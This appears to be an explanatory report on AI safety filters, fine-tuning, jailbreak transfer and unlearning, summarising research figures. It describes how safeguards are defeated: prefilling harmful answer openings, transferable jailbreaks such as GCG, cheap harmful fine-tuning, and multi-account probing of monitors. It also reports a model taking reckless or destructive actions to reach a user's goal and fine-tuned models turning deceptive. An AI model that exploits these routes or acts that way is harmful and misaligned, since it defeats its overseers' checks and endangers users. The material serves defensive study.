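The next release relaxed the cybersecurity rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session, partly because the company now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits. By September, the rules therefore permitted most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained in June. Anthropic's testers had found no jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its scale.

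Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November, are still a single model with two sets of filters, and Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which biologists and security teams can apply for Mythos. The filters barely lower Fable's performance outside the restricted areas. On a test of scientific computing work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the filters.

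### Can a weaker filter catch everything?

A filter has to use much less computing power than the model it guards, because one that used as much would double the computing needed for every answer. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some models an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that the model can act on but that no filter with less computing power than the model can tell apart from harmless ones. They prove a similar result for filters on outputs and conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety.

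The theorem shows that such models exist, but not how often the filter on a real product will fail or whether an attacker could find the prompts in practice. It covers filters that can't see inside the model, whereas Anthropic's probe reads the main model's activations and so can benefit from computation that a small filter couldn't do by itself. That seems to be the right direction, but nobody has proved that it avoids the problem.

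Anthropic wrote at the launch that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It expects its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them when someone gets past them.

Detection matters so much because attackers can keep trying, and even a small miss rate adds up. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, independently, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

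1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. An automated attacker can make 500 attempts in an afternoon, so such a filter would be close to useless against anyone persistent.

As with a model's own refusals, real attempts to get past a filter aren't independent of one another. Repeating a blocked request rarely helps, but attackers learn from each block. Once an attempt works, the attacker can reuse or share the method, and the filter will miss nearly every request that uses it until the company retrains the filter.

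Monitoring changes the sum because it limits n. Let m be the chance that an attempt gets through and d the chance that the company closes the account after a blocked one. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds from that account is

m / (m + (1 − m)d)

With no monitoring, d is zero and the attacker eventually succeeds. With m at 1% and d at 20%, the attacker's chance of success is 4.8%, however many attempts they plan to make. But someone with ten accounts has a 39% chance of succeeding with at least one, so the company also has to make new accounts hard to get or detect when several belong to the same person.

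A filter is also more effective against long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and the filter has an 80% chance of missing each one, again independently, it still has a 98.8% chance of catching at least one. This may partly explain why the British testers got single answers within hours but couldn't reliably complete a long attack. The filter gives less protection where a single answer is enough to do serious harm.

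A company has to keep records to catch slow attacks. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which some business customers disliked. With Fable 5.1, it announced a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitoring can still run there, but by default the customer does any human review. Until that system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the model with no retention, so it has given up some of its ability to find attacks afterwards, at least for those customers.

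Safety filters don't help if someone steals the model's weights, because the filters aren't part of them. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a highly capable state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unfiltered biology abilities, for instance by theft.

### What the filters leave alone

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters for a few dangerous subjects, so it has the same faults in the rest of its conversations. When Anthropic sent both versions harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy, without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time and Mythos 5 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic's testers also found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and the company expects Fable 5 to behave similarly.

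A company could train more classifiers for such problems, and a children's product would need classifiers for cruelty and sexual content. But the company has to know about a fault before it can write rules for it, and recklessness is harder to recognise in a single exchange than a question about nerve agents. The new model had also become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected this in its own app by changing the system prompt, but other companies' products built on Fable 5 don't automatically include that prompt. Anthropic said it was working on the problem in the training of future models.

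## Does fine-tuning remove unwanted behaviour or only suppress it?

A company that finds a fault in its flagship model can fine-tune it to behave differently. Unlike a prompt or a filter, this changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning is good at changing what a model usually does, but it mostly leaves the old ability or habit in the weights, and more training or an unusual prompt may bring it back. It can also do unintended damage. Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and training on bad answers in one subject can make it behave badly in others.

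### What the training changes

Supervised fine-tuning, the kind that uses example answers, makes those answers more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as choosing a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The symbol θ stands for the original weights, and example i has a system prompt sᵢ, a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Because of the logarithm, a word changes the weights a lot if the model gave it a 1% chance, but barely changes them if the model gave it a 99% chance. A flagship that already writes friendly English therefore learns mainly from the places where the examples differ from its usual answers, such as the start of a refusal. The formula has no term for forgetting, so old abilities change only as a side effect.

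Reinforcement learning from feedback rewards the model's own answers, using scores from people or from a model trained on their ratings. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

For a school version, a developer might use both methods, training the model first on example lessons and then with rewards for the answers that teachers prefer. Many developers save memory with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. If the extra weights are stored separately, anyone who has the model can delete them and get the flagship back.

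### What would count as removal

Fine-tuning has removed a behaviour if no prompt brings it out, researchers can't find it in the model's activations, and teaching the behaviour again takes as long as teaching it to a similar model that never learned it. If even one prompt, small edit or short retraining brings the behaviour back, fine-tuning only suppressed it. Nobody can try every prompt, so a claim of removal is always provisional.

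The comparison with a model that never learned the behaviour is important because models learn fast. If a chatbot fine-tuned to stop swearing starts again after training on 100 examples of swearing, that is only weak evidence that the behaviour was still there, since a model that had never learned to swear might learn just as quickly.

Many products also don't need unwanted behaviour removed, only reliably suppressed. A school that wants a chatbot not to flatter pupils has little reason to care whether it could write a flattering speech for a play. Suppression is much less adequate if strangers can download the model's weights.

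### Counting letters and writing stories

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined whether fine-tuning removes behaviour in models small enough to study closely. They pretrained a model to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

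After gentle fine-tuning, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" around an ability that was still there. In some cases, a higher learning rate, which changes the model more at each training step, damaged the old ability.

They also trained models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One fine-tuned version wrote twists in 12% of its stories, but this rose to 56% after 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31%. The percentages are nearly all multiples of a sixteenth, so the samples were probably tiny. Still, all six fine-tuned versions wrote twists more often than the control after both 30 and 300 steps,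 as we would expect if fine-tuning had only suppressed the behaviour.

### The first few words of an answer

A chatbot can also seem safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

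To see whether safety training had worked this way, the researchers compared the probabilities that the chat model and the base model gave to each token of a harmful answer. The two differed most in the first few tokens. This makes sense if we split up the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues once started. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first probability. An attacker who can write the opening of the model's answer then bypasses that reduction. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%.

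Ordinary training gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People rarely write examples in which the model starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never gets scored on what it would do halfway through.

Newer work suggests that this weakness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually worn off, the average suppression score rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This is good evidence that safety training can affect the whole answer. But the suppression score measures how unlikely the unsafe text has become, so it does not show whether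 training removed any of the unwanted behaviour.

Even a model with shallow safety training may contain the information it needs to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the model's activations separate harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. Researchers can read this difference by interrupting the answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

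### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general reason why fine-tuning is fragile: a model has seen far more pretraining text than safety examples. They treat the model as a program that compresses its training data, since good prediction allows good compression. Suppose the model then gets a small amount of new training on something else. Their theorem says that, up to a constant factor,

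loss of fit to the safety data ≈ k × loss of fit to the pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. For the invented flagship and its school fine-tuning, k would again be 100,000.

That number is too idealised to use as a forecast, because the theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats the three datasets as if the model compressed them together, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining.

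Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained the versions on each other's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). They also trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

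This "rebound" experiment trained the models on unsafe examples, so it can't show that they drift back by themselves. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still bases a defence on the theory. For a school or a clinic, though, the effect of harmless new training matters more.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In a 2023 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Deliberate attacks had a larger effect, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its share to 88.8%.

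A small amount of fine-tuning can still make a model give far more harmful answers. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples, and the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for a version first trained on 256 extra safety examples rose from 0% to 85.7%, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

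These numbers are alarming, but the training was harsh. It updated every weight, went through the examples five times and used a learning rate two and a half times the official one for Llama-2 in the 2023 study. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop that a company would probably notice.

With LoRA, the same model gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of requests after 100 examples, fewer than before. After 5,000 examples the rate was 44.8%, so LoRA had only delayed the problem. The Qwen model's rate after 5,000 examples was still only 9.1%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A developer can't rely on the subject of the examples or the use of LoRA to preserve refusals.

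Earlier researchers had attributed the harmful answers to a few harmless examples that happened to push the weights against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that, by one measure, conflicted least with that training. The model with extra safety training still gave harmful answers to 54.2% of requests, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random examples.

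The fine-tuned Llama model still contained a signal for refusing, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it near the output. Copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing at the start of an answer. Training on 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%.

So the harmless training had only suppressed the refusals. This is encouraging for repairing models, and it fits the older finding that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour dramatically while leaving most of its internals unchanged. But all of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues say it is an open question whether the largest models behave the same way.

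### When narrow training has broad effects

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on bad examples can cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers containing undisclosed security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

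The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. This broad misalignment largely disappeared from the standard tests when the training examples included a user asking for insecure code for a class.

The follow-up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is more relevant to a clinic or a school. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, education and several other subjects, and every dataset caused significant broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they're also harder to find when checking a dataset.

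Not every customised model turns malicious. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result but found that training on insecure code consistently caused misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also came late. In its run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared.

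Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader test with 13 fine-tuning datasets and eight open models. They measured the rise in each kind of bad behaviour as a share of the room left for it to rise:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of test answers before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, Δ is 0.4. Average Δ across eight behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which also lost some general ability, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Deception was the most consistent problem. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 overall but 0.425 on deception.

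Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and broad misalignment, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict a stronger effect above 200 billion. The two newest models were the least affected. That could be progress, although LoRA changes only part of the Qwen model's unusual design. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no broad misalignment, so the bad answers were responsible, and it is worth checking the examples before training.

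### Changing what is already there

Training a model on bad code can make it give bad medical advice. One explanation is that pretraining leaves the model able to imitate many kinds of character, and bad examples strengthen a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives direct evidence for this. Four unrelated kinds of bad training shared a small set of directions in the model's activations, and these directions existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

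Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning moved activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test questions. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's internal representations quite broadly. In these cases it seems to have amplified something the flagship already contained, which is evidence against the idea that a narrow version is automatically safer.

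The evidence isn't settled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost instantly, but that differences in answer length largely explained this. When the answers were of similar length, the models could still go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Some reported changes, whether towards misalignment or recovery, may therefore be shallower than they look.

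The clearest case of hidden suppression comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

In another test, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes that included poison, and the rest was harmless recipes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Similarly, if a clinic's training data included a batch of bad answers about one drug, the resulting model might pass general tests but fail on questions resembling that batch. This extrapolates from deliberately corrupted data, but it's easy to test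 for.

### Protecting a model during fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to add examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 500 safety examples lowered the rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did no better.

Safety training afterwards looks more promising. Besides the repair with 10 examples, Guo and colleagues found that 50 were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Emergent misalignment may be harder to fix. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, which greatly reduced misalignment but didn't remove it. It nearly vanished from answers to the standard questions, but was about ten times as common with the coding prompt,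 though still only 0.41%.

Before anyone customises a model, its developer can also train it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples that often began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. Starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens then produced a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and general helpfulness fell only slightly. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the model's refusals less than before, but harmful fine-tuning could still make it comply with harmful requests.

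The same researchers designed a way to protect the start of an answer while the rest of the model learns. At each token t, their method multiplies the usual training update by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

where rₜ is the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, and βₜ sets how strict the limit is. At the beginning rₜ is 1, so wₜ is also 1 and training proceeds normally. If a token becomes ten times as likely as before, a strict setting of β = 2 cuts its update to 2% of normal, while a loose setting of 0.1 leaves it at 89%. The researchers used strict settings for the first five tokens and a loose one for the rest.

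Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers to 4.6% with this limit, compared with 88.9% without the limit. When the model was instead trained to summarise conversations, the rate was 3.2% with the limit and 23.4% without it, and the limit barely affected the quality of the summaries. The limit reduced performance more on maths problems, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

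Attackers can bypass a defence that protects only the first tokens of a response. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attack that trains a model to refuse harmless requests before complying with them, so the dangerous part comes after the protected tokens. *RefusalGuard* instead protects the internal structure behind refusals during training. Models fine-tuned on maths with this method stayed much safer than those fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA.

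Training less is another option. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid emergent misalignment by stopping early, while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. They couldn't inspect GPT-4o partway through training, so they used a much lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Most of these methods require control over the training itself. A school or clinic that buys fine-tuning as a service may control little more than the examples, so the provider has to supply the other protections. The customer can still check that the answers in its data are correct and test the finished model for refusals. Some of those tests should resemble the training data in subject and format, because Dubiński and colleagues used such tests to find the behaviour that standard questions had missed.

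## Do jailbreaks found on a model work on its fine-tuned versions?

Jailbreaks found on a model often work on its fine-tuned versions, at least for small open models. If fine-tuning leaves much of a model's old behaviour in its weights, a jailbreak that works on a flagship may also work on a school or clinic version made from it. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% to 89% of attempts with its best attack worked on both the original model and its fine-tuned versions. But many of the same jailbreaks also worked on unrelated models, so a shared origin is only part of the explanation.

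### An attacker who never sees the target

Tan and colleagues considered an attacker who can download the original model but can't inspect the fine-tuned version or send it a message. They started with eight open chat models that had already been through safety training, including three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of five ordinary datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of maths problems), producing 40 fine-tuned models.

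The fine-tuning was fairly light, with a single pass through the data. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests that came without a jailbreak, so the attacks succeeded because of the jailbreaks, not the weaker refusals that training on harmless data can cause.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests and made a jailbreak for each, using the original model. They then tried the jailbreaks on the fine-tuned versions and calculated

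transfer success rate = jailbreaks that work on both models / jailbreaks tried

A jailbreak that fails on the original counts as a failure even if it happens to work on the fine-tuned version.

A language model classified each answer as harmful or not. To check its accuracy, two people read 50 answers that it had counted as successes, all from one version of Llama-2-7B. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 of them, while the other 13 engaged with the request but were vague or incomplete. Counting only the usable answers would lower that version's success rate from 69% to about 51%.

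### How many jailbreaks survived

The researchers first used GCG, an automated attack from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper on jailbreaks that transfer between models. GCG's prompts transferred best to versions of the model the researchers had used to make them. GCG's average success rate across each model's five versions ranged from 9.4% for Llama-2-13B to 39.6% for Baichuan2-7B. Some other existing attacks did better on particular models, reaching up to 78.6%. The researchers' own attack, designed for transfer, averaged between 62.6% and 89.0%.

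Part of this gap arises because the new attack also works better on the original models. On the original Llama-2-7B, GCG worked for 45% of requests and the new attack for 87%. Dividing the transfer rates by these figures gives a rough estimate of the share of working jailbreaks that still worked after fine-tuning, which is 54% for GCG and 80% for the new attack. Across all eight models, the estimates are 36–56% for GCG and 67–89% for the new attack. Fine-tuning on an ordinary task therefore seems to disable about half of GCG's working prompts, but only about a fifth of the new attack's.

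Access to the original helped the attacker a lot. DAN, a well-known role-playing prompt that doesn't depend on any particular model, worked in at most 9% of cases. On the versions of Llama-2-7B, the new attack succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 47.4% for GCG, even though GCG had full access to the fine-tuned weights. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret therefore gives little protection if the original is public. When the attacker could also send messages to the fine-tuned versions, as any customer of a real product could, success rose from 66–78% to 75–85%.

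Further training with reinforcement learning from feedback helped only moderately, lowering the rate from 69% to 62% for one version of Llama-2-7B and by 5 to 13 percentage points across the eight models. The rewards came from a general-purpose model of people's preferences, so training aimed specifically at jailbreaks might do better.

Tan and colleagues also found that the original model's activations contain a good deal of information about which jailbreaks will survive fine-tuning. They trained linear probes on those activations and the jailbreak results from four fine-tuned versions, then tested the probes on the fifth. For Llama-2-7B, the probes were right about 75% of the time when they used activations from roughly the 15th layer onwards. This held even when the fifth version had been fine-tuned on maths and the other four hadn't.

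### Adding protections

A company training a restricted version to do maths would probably also add examples of refusals to the training data and a safety reminder to the system prompt. Tan and colleagues tried both, along with some less common protections, and measured how often their own attack still transferred.

| Protection added | Llama-2-7B | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 76% |
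| 1,000 examples of refusals | 66.6% | 65% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 64.8% | 70% |
| 1,000 examples labelled with the user's intent | 58.8% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers | 54.6% | 59% |
| PGP-Guard | 18.2% | 26% |

These results come closest to testing a deliberate restriction, and they are discouraging. The refusal examples lowered the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B by only three percentage points. They worked better on some other models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate fell from 86.2% to 66.0%, but most of the attacks still succeeded. One likely reason is that the models already refused plain harmful requests, so training on more such refusals had little effect. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training can be shallow.

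Circuit breakers, a stronger intervention, use extra training to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers instead of teaching the model what to write. Even with circuit breakers, more than half of the attacks on Llama-2-7B's versions worked. A filter for unnatural text stopped none of the attacks, because the jailbreaks read like ordinary language.

PGP-Guard, the researchers' own defence, did much better. Before fine-tuning, the defender secretly reorders and rescales some of the model's weights without changing its outputs. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same after fine-tuning.

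The result is slightly puzzling because, until fine-tuning starts, the altered model gives exactly the same answers as the public one, so it must have the same jailbreaks. The benefit must come from how the altered weights change during fine-tuning. It would be good to see another group reproduce the result. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the protected weights might be able to undo the defence.

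### The same jailbreaks often work on unrelated models

The fine-tuned models may have inherited their weaknesses, and a company might avoid them by pretraining a separate model. To test this, we need to know how often the same jailbreaks work on models that don't share weights.

Tan and colleagues tested jailbreaks made on each original model against fine-tuned versions of that model and of the others. Many combinations had success rates above 60%. The rate was usually highest when the target was fine-tuned from the model the jailbreaks were made on, but jailbreaks made on Qwen-7B worked better on a version of DeepSeek's model than on Qwen-7B's own version.

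Jailbreaks found on Llama-2-13B worked about 37% of the time on fine-tuned versions of other models and 62% of the time on its own fine-tuned version. If an attacker can expect a 37% success rate without any shared weights, pretraining the restricted model separately would have lowered the success rate by only 25 percentage points. The reduction would have been smaller for original models whose jailbreaks worked more often on versions of other models.

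Separate pretraining looks much better against GCG, an older attack. GCG jailbreaks made on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together worked 40.2% of the time on versions of Llama-2-7B, but only 0.6% to 21.8% of the time on versions of the other seven models. The 0.6% was for Llama-2-13B, which Meta released in the same series but pretrained separately. This suggests that a separate set of weights can block an attack even when the developer and training methods are the same, although Llama-2-13B was also among the hardest models to break with any attack.

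The stronger attack removed much of this advantage. Separate pretraining therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and it will likely give less protection as attacks improve.

### Why jailbreaks cross between models

Jailbreaks may transfer between models because different models come to represent text in similar ways, so an input that exploits one model's representation also exploits another's. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open models from three families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected 10 answers to each combination from every model.

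To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, which they called its neighbours. They then calculated

similarity = neighbours that both models have / neighbours that either model has

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. The prompts are harmless, so the measure doesn't depend on when the models refuse.

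Among the 380 pairings, Angell and colleagues found none in which the models were highly similar but jailbreaks transferred poorly. But some fairly dissimilar models also shared many jailbreaks, so low similarity doesn't guarantee protection. Similarity and transfer were more closely related when both models had at least 14 billion parameters. Jailbreaks that worked more consistently on the first model were also more likely to work on the second.

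The correlation alone can't show that similarity causes transfer, so the researchers increased similarity on purpose. In each of three pairs of models, they trained one to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated, even though the training included none of that model's answers to harmful requests. This is fairly strong evidence that similar representations help jailbreaks transfer.

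It also helps explain the results for fine-tuned versions. A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of the original, and gentle training on maths or code probably leaves most of its representations unchanged. Separately pretrained models don't start as copies, but they may still end up fairly similar, especially if their developers use much of the same text.

In a more detailed study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked at the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The jailbreaks that transferred best were mainly those that moved the activations strongly away from refusal. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a jailbreak made for one would work on the other.

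Jailbreaks in images mostly fail to transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes this to each model converting images into activations in its own way, whereas text enters through a shared set of tokens. The paper argues that attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only when the other model's representations are arranged similarly.

### Contests on larger models

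Most of the evidence on leading commercial models comes from contests in which people attack AI agents. These contests test whether attackers can inject prompts or get agents to break company rules, which is slightly different from getting a model to give forbidden information. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that, among 22 models, those from the same family or developer had similar weaknesses, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily tell whether shared weights, shared data or similar training methods caused the similarity.

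Transfer between commercial models also depends heavily on which model the attacker starts with. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected successful attacks on 13 models and reran 2,679 of them on those models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. The contestants who wrote the attacks could adapt a successful one for use on another model, which may have made transfer look more common than it is.

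If a company makes a restricted version substantially harder to break than the flagship, many of the flagship's easier jailbreaks should fail on it. But customising a model can weaken its refusals, and a version that is easier to break than the original would probably be vulnerable to most of the original's jailbreaks.

Transfer is also less common when an attack has to achieve something more demanding. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get payment agents to make forbidden payments. In the levels where the agent's instructions didn't simply tell it to comply, 73 attacks using several messages beat at least one of 14 models. Of these, 33 beat only one model, and none beat more than five. *APort Vault* concludes that switching models would probably stop a known attack but give no general protection. Attackers found it much easier to get several models to request a forbidden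 payment than to get such a payment through.

### How far the results apply

The main study used small models from 2023 and 2024. Tan and colleagues also tested two Llama models with 70 billion parameters and found transfer rates of 52% to 64%, but they fine-tuned these with LoRA rather than fully. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA's extra weights were only about 0.06% of the model, so the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter models were probably still very close to their originals.

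The five training tasks also weren't meant to restrict a model for a particular audience. A company making a children's version might train it on far more than 1,000 refusals, include jailbreaks among the examples and reward the model for resisting new ones. Light additions to ordinary fine-tuning left most of the tested jailbreaks working, but the results don't show how much a large, deliberate effort could achieve.

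The attack also requires the original model's weights, which the developers of most flagships keep private, so it is a more immediate concern for a company that builds a school or clinic product on an open-weight model. Keeping the choice of model secret may not help much, since Tan and colleagues cite research that identified a product's original model from its answers with over 90% accuracy.

Private weights don't rule out transfer either. An attacker can look for jailbreaks by talking to the flagship and then try them on the restricted version. The imitation experiments suggest that an attacker could also train an open model on a private flagship's harmless answers and use it as a stand-in. But the imitated models were open and had at most 27 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well this would work on a leading commercial model.

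Finally, the transfer rates are for models without a separate safety classifier, which Angell and colleagues recommend as a protection against jailbreaks that transfer.

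## Can knowledge be removed from a finished model?

Researchers can train a finished model to fail nearly every question about a dangerous subject, but they haven't found a reliable way to remove the knowledge itself. With the best-studied unlearning methods, a small amount of retraining brings most of the correct answers back. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, which users can retrain. Unlearning may still help in a product that people can only chat with, because prompts usually recover less knowledge than retraining does.

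The appeal of unlearning is that a jailbreak can't extract information that is no longer there.

### Two ways to make a model forget

To make a model unlearn a subject, a developer usually needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the material to remove, such as papers on making viruses more infectious. The retain set covers material the model should still handle normally.

Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, changes the weights to raise the model's loss on the forget set. The loss on a text is high when the model gives that text a low probability. To protect the model's other abilities, developers often add ordinary training on the retain set and minimise

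L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

where α sets how much weight the retain set gets. This combination is known as gradient difference.

The first term can do a lot of damage because the loss on a token has no upper limit. For a token with probability p, the loss is −log p, which is 0.7 when p is 50% and 6.9 when p is 0.1%. Training can therefore keep lowering L long after the model has stopped giving useful answers about the subject, and the damage can spread to ordinary language.

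A variant called negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. It multiplies the gradient ascent update by

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

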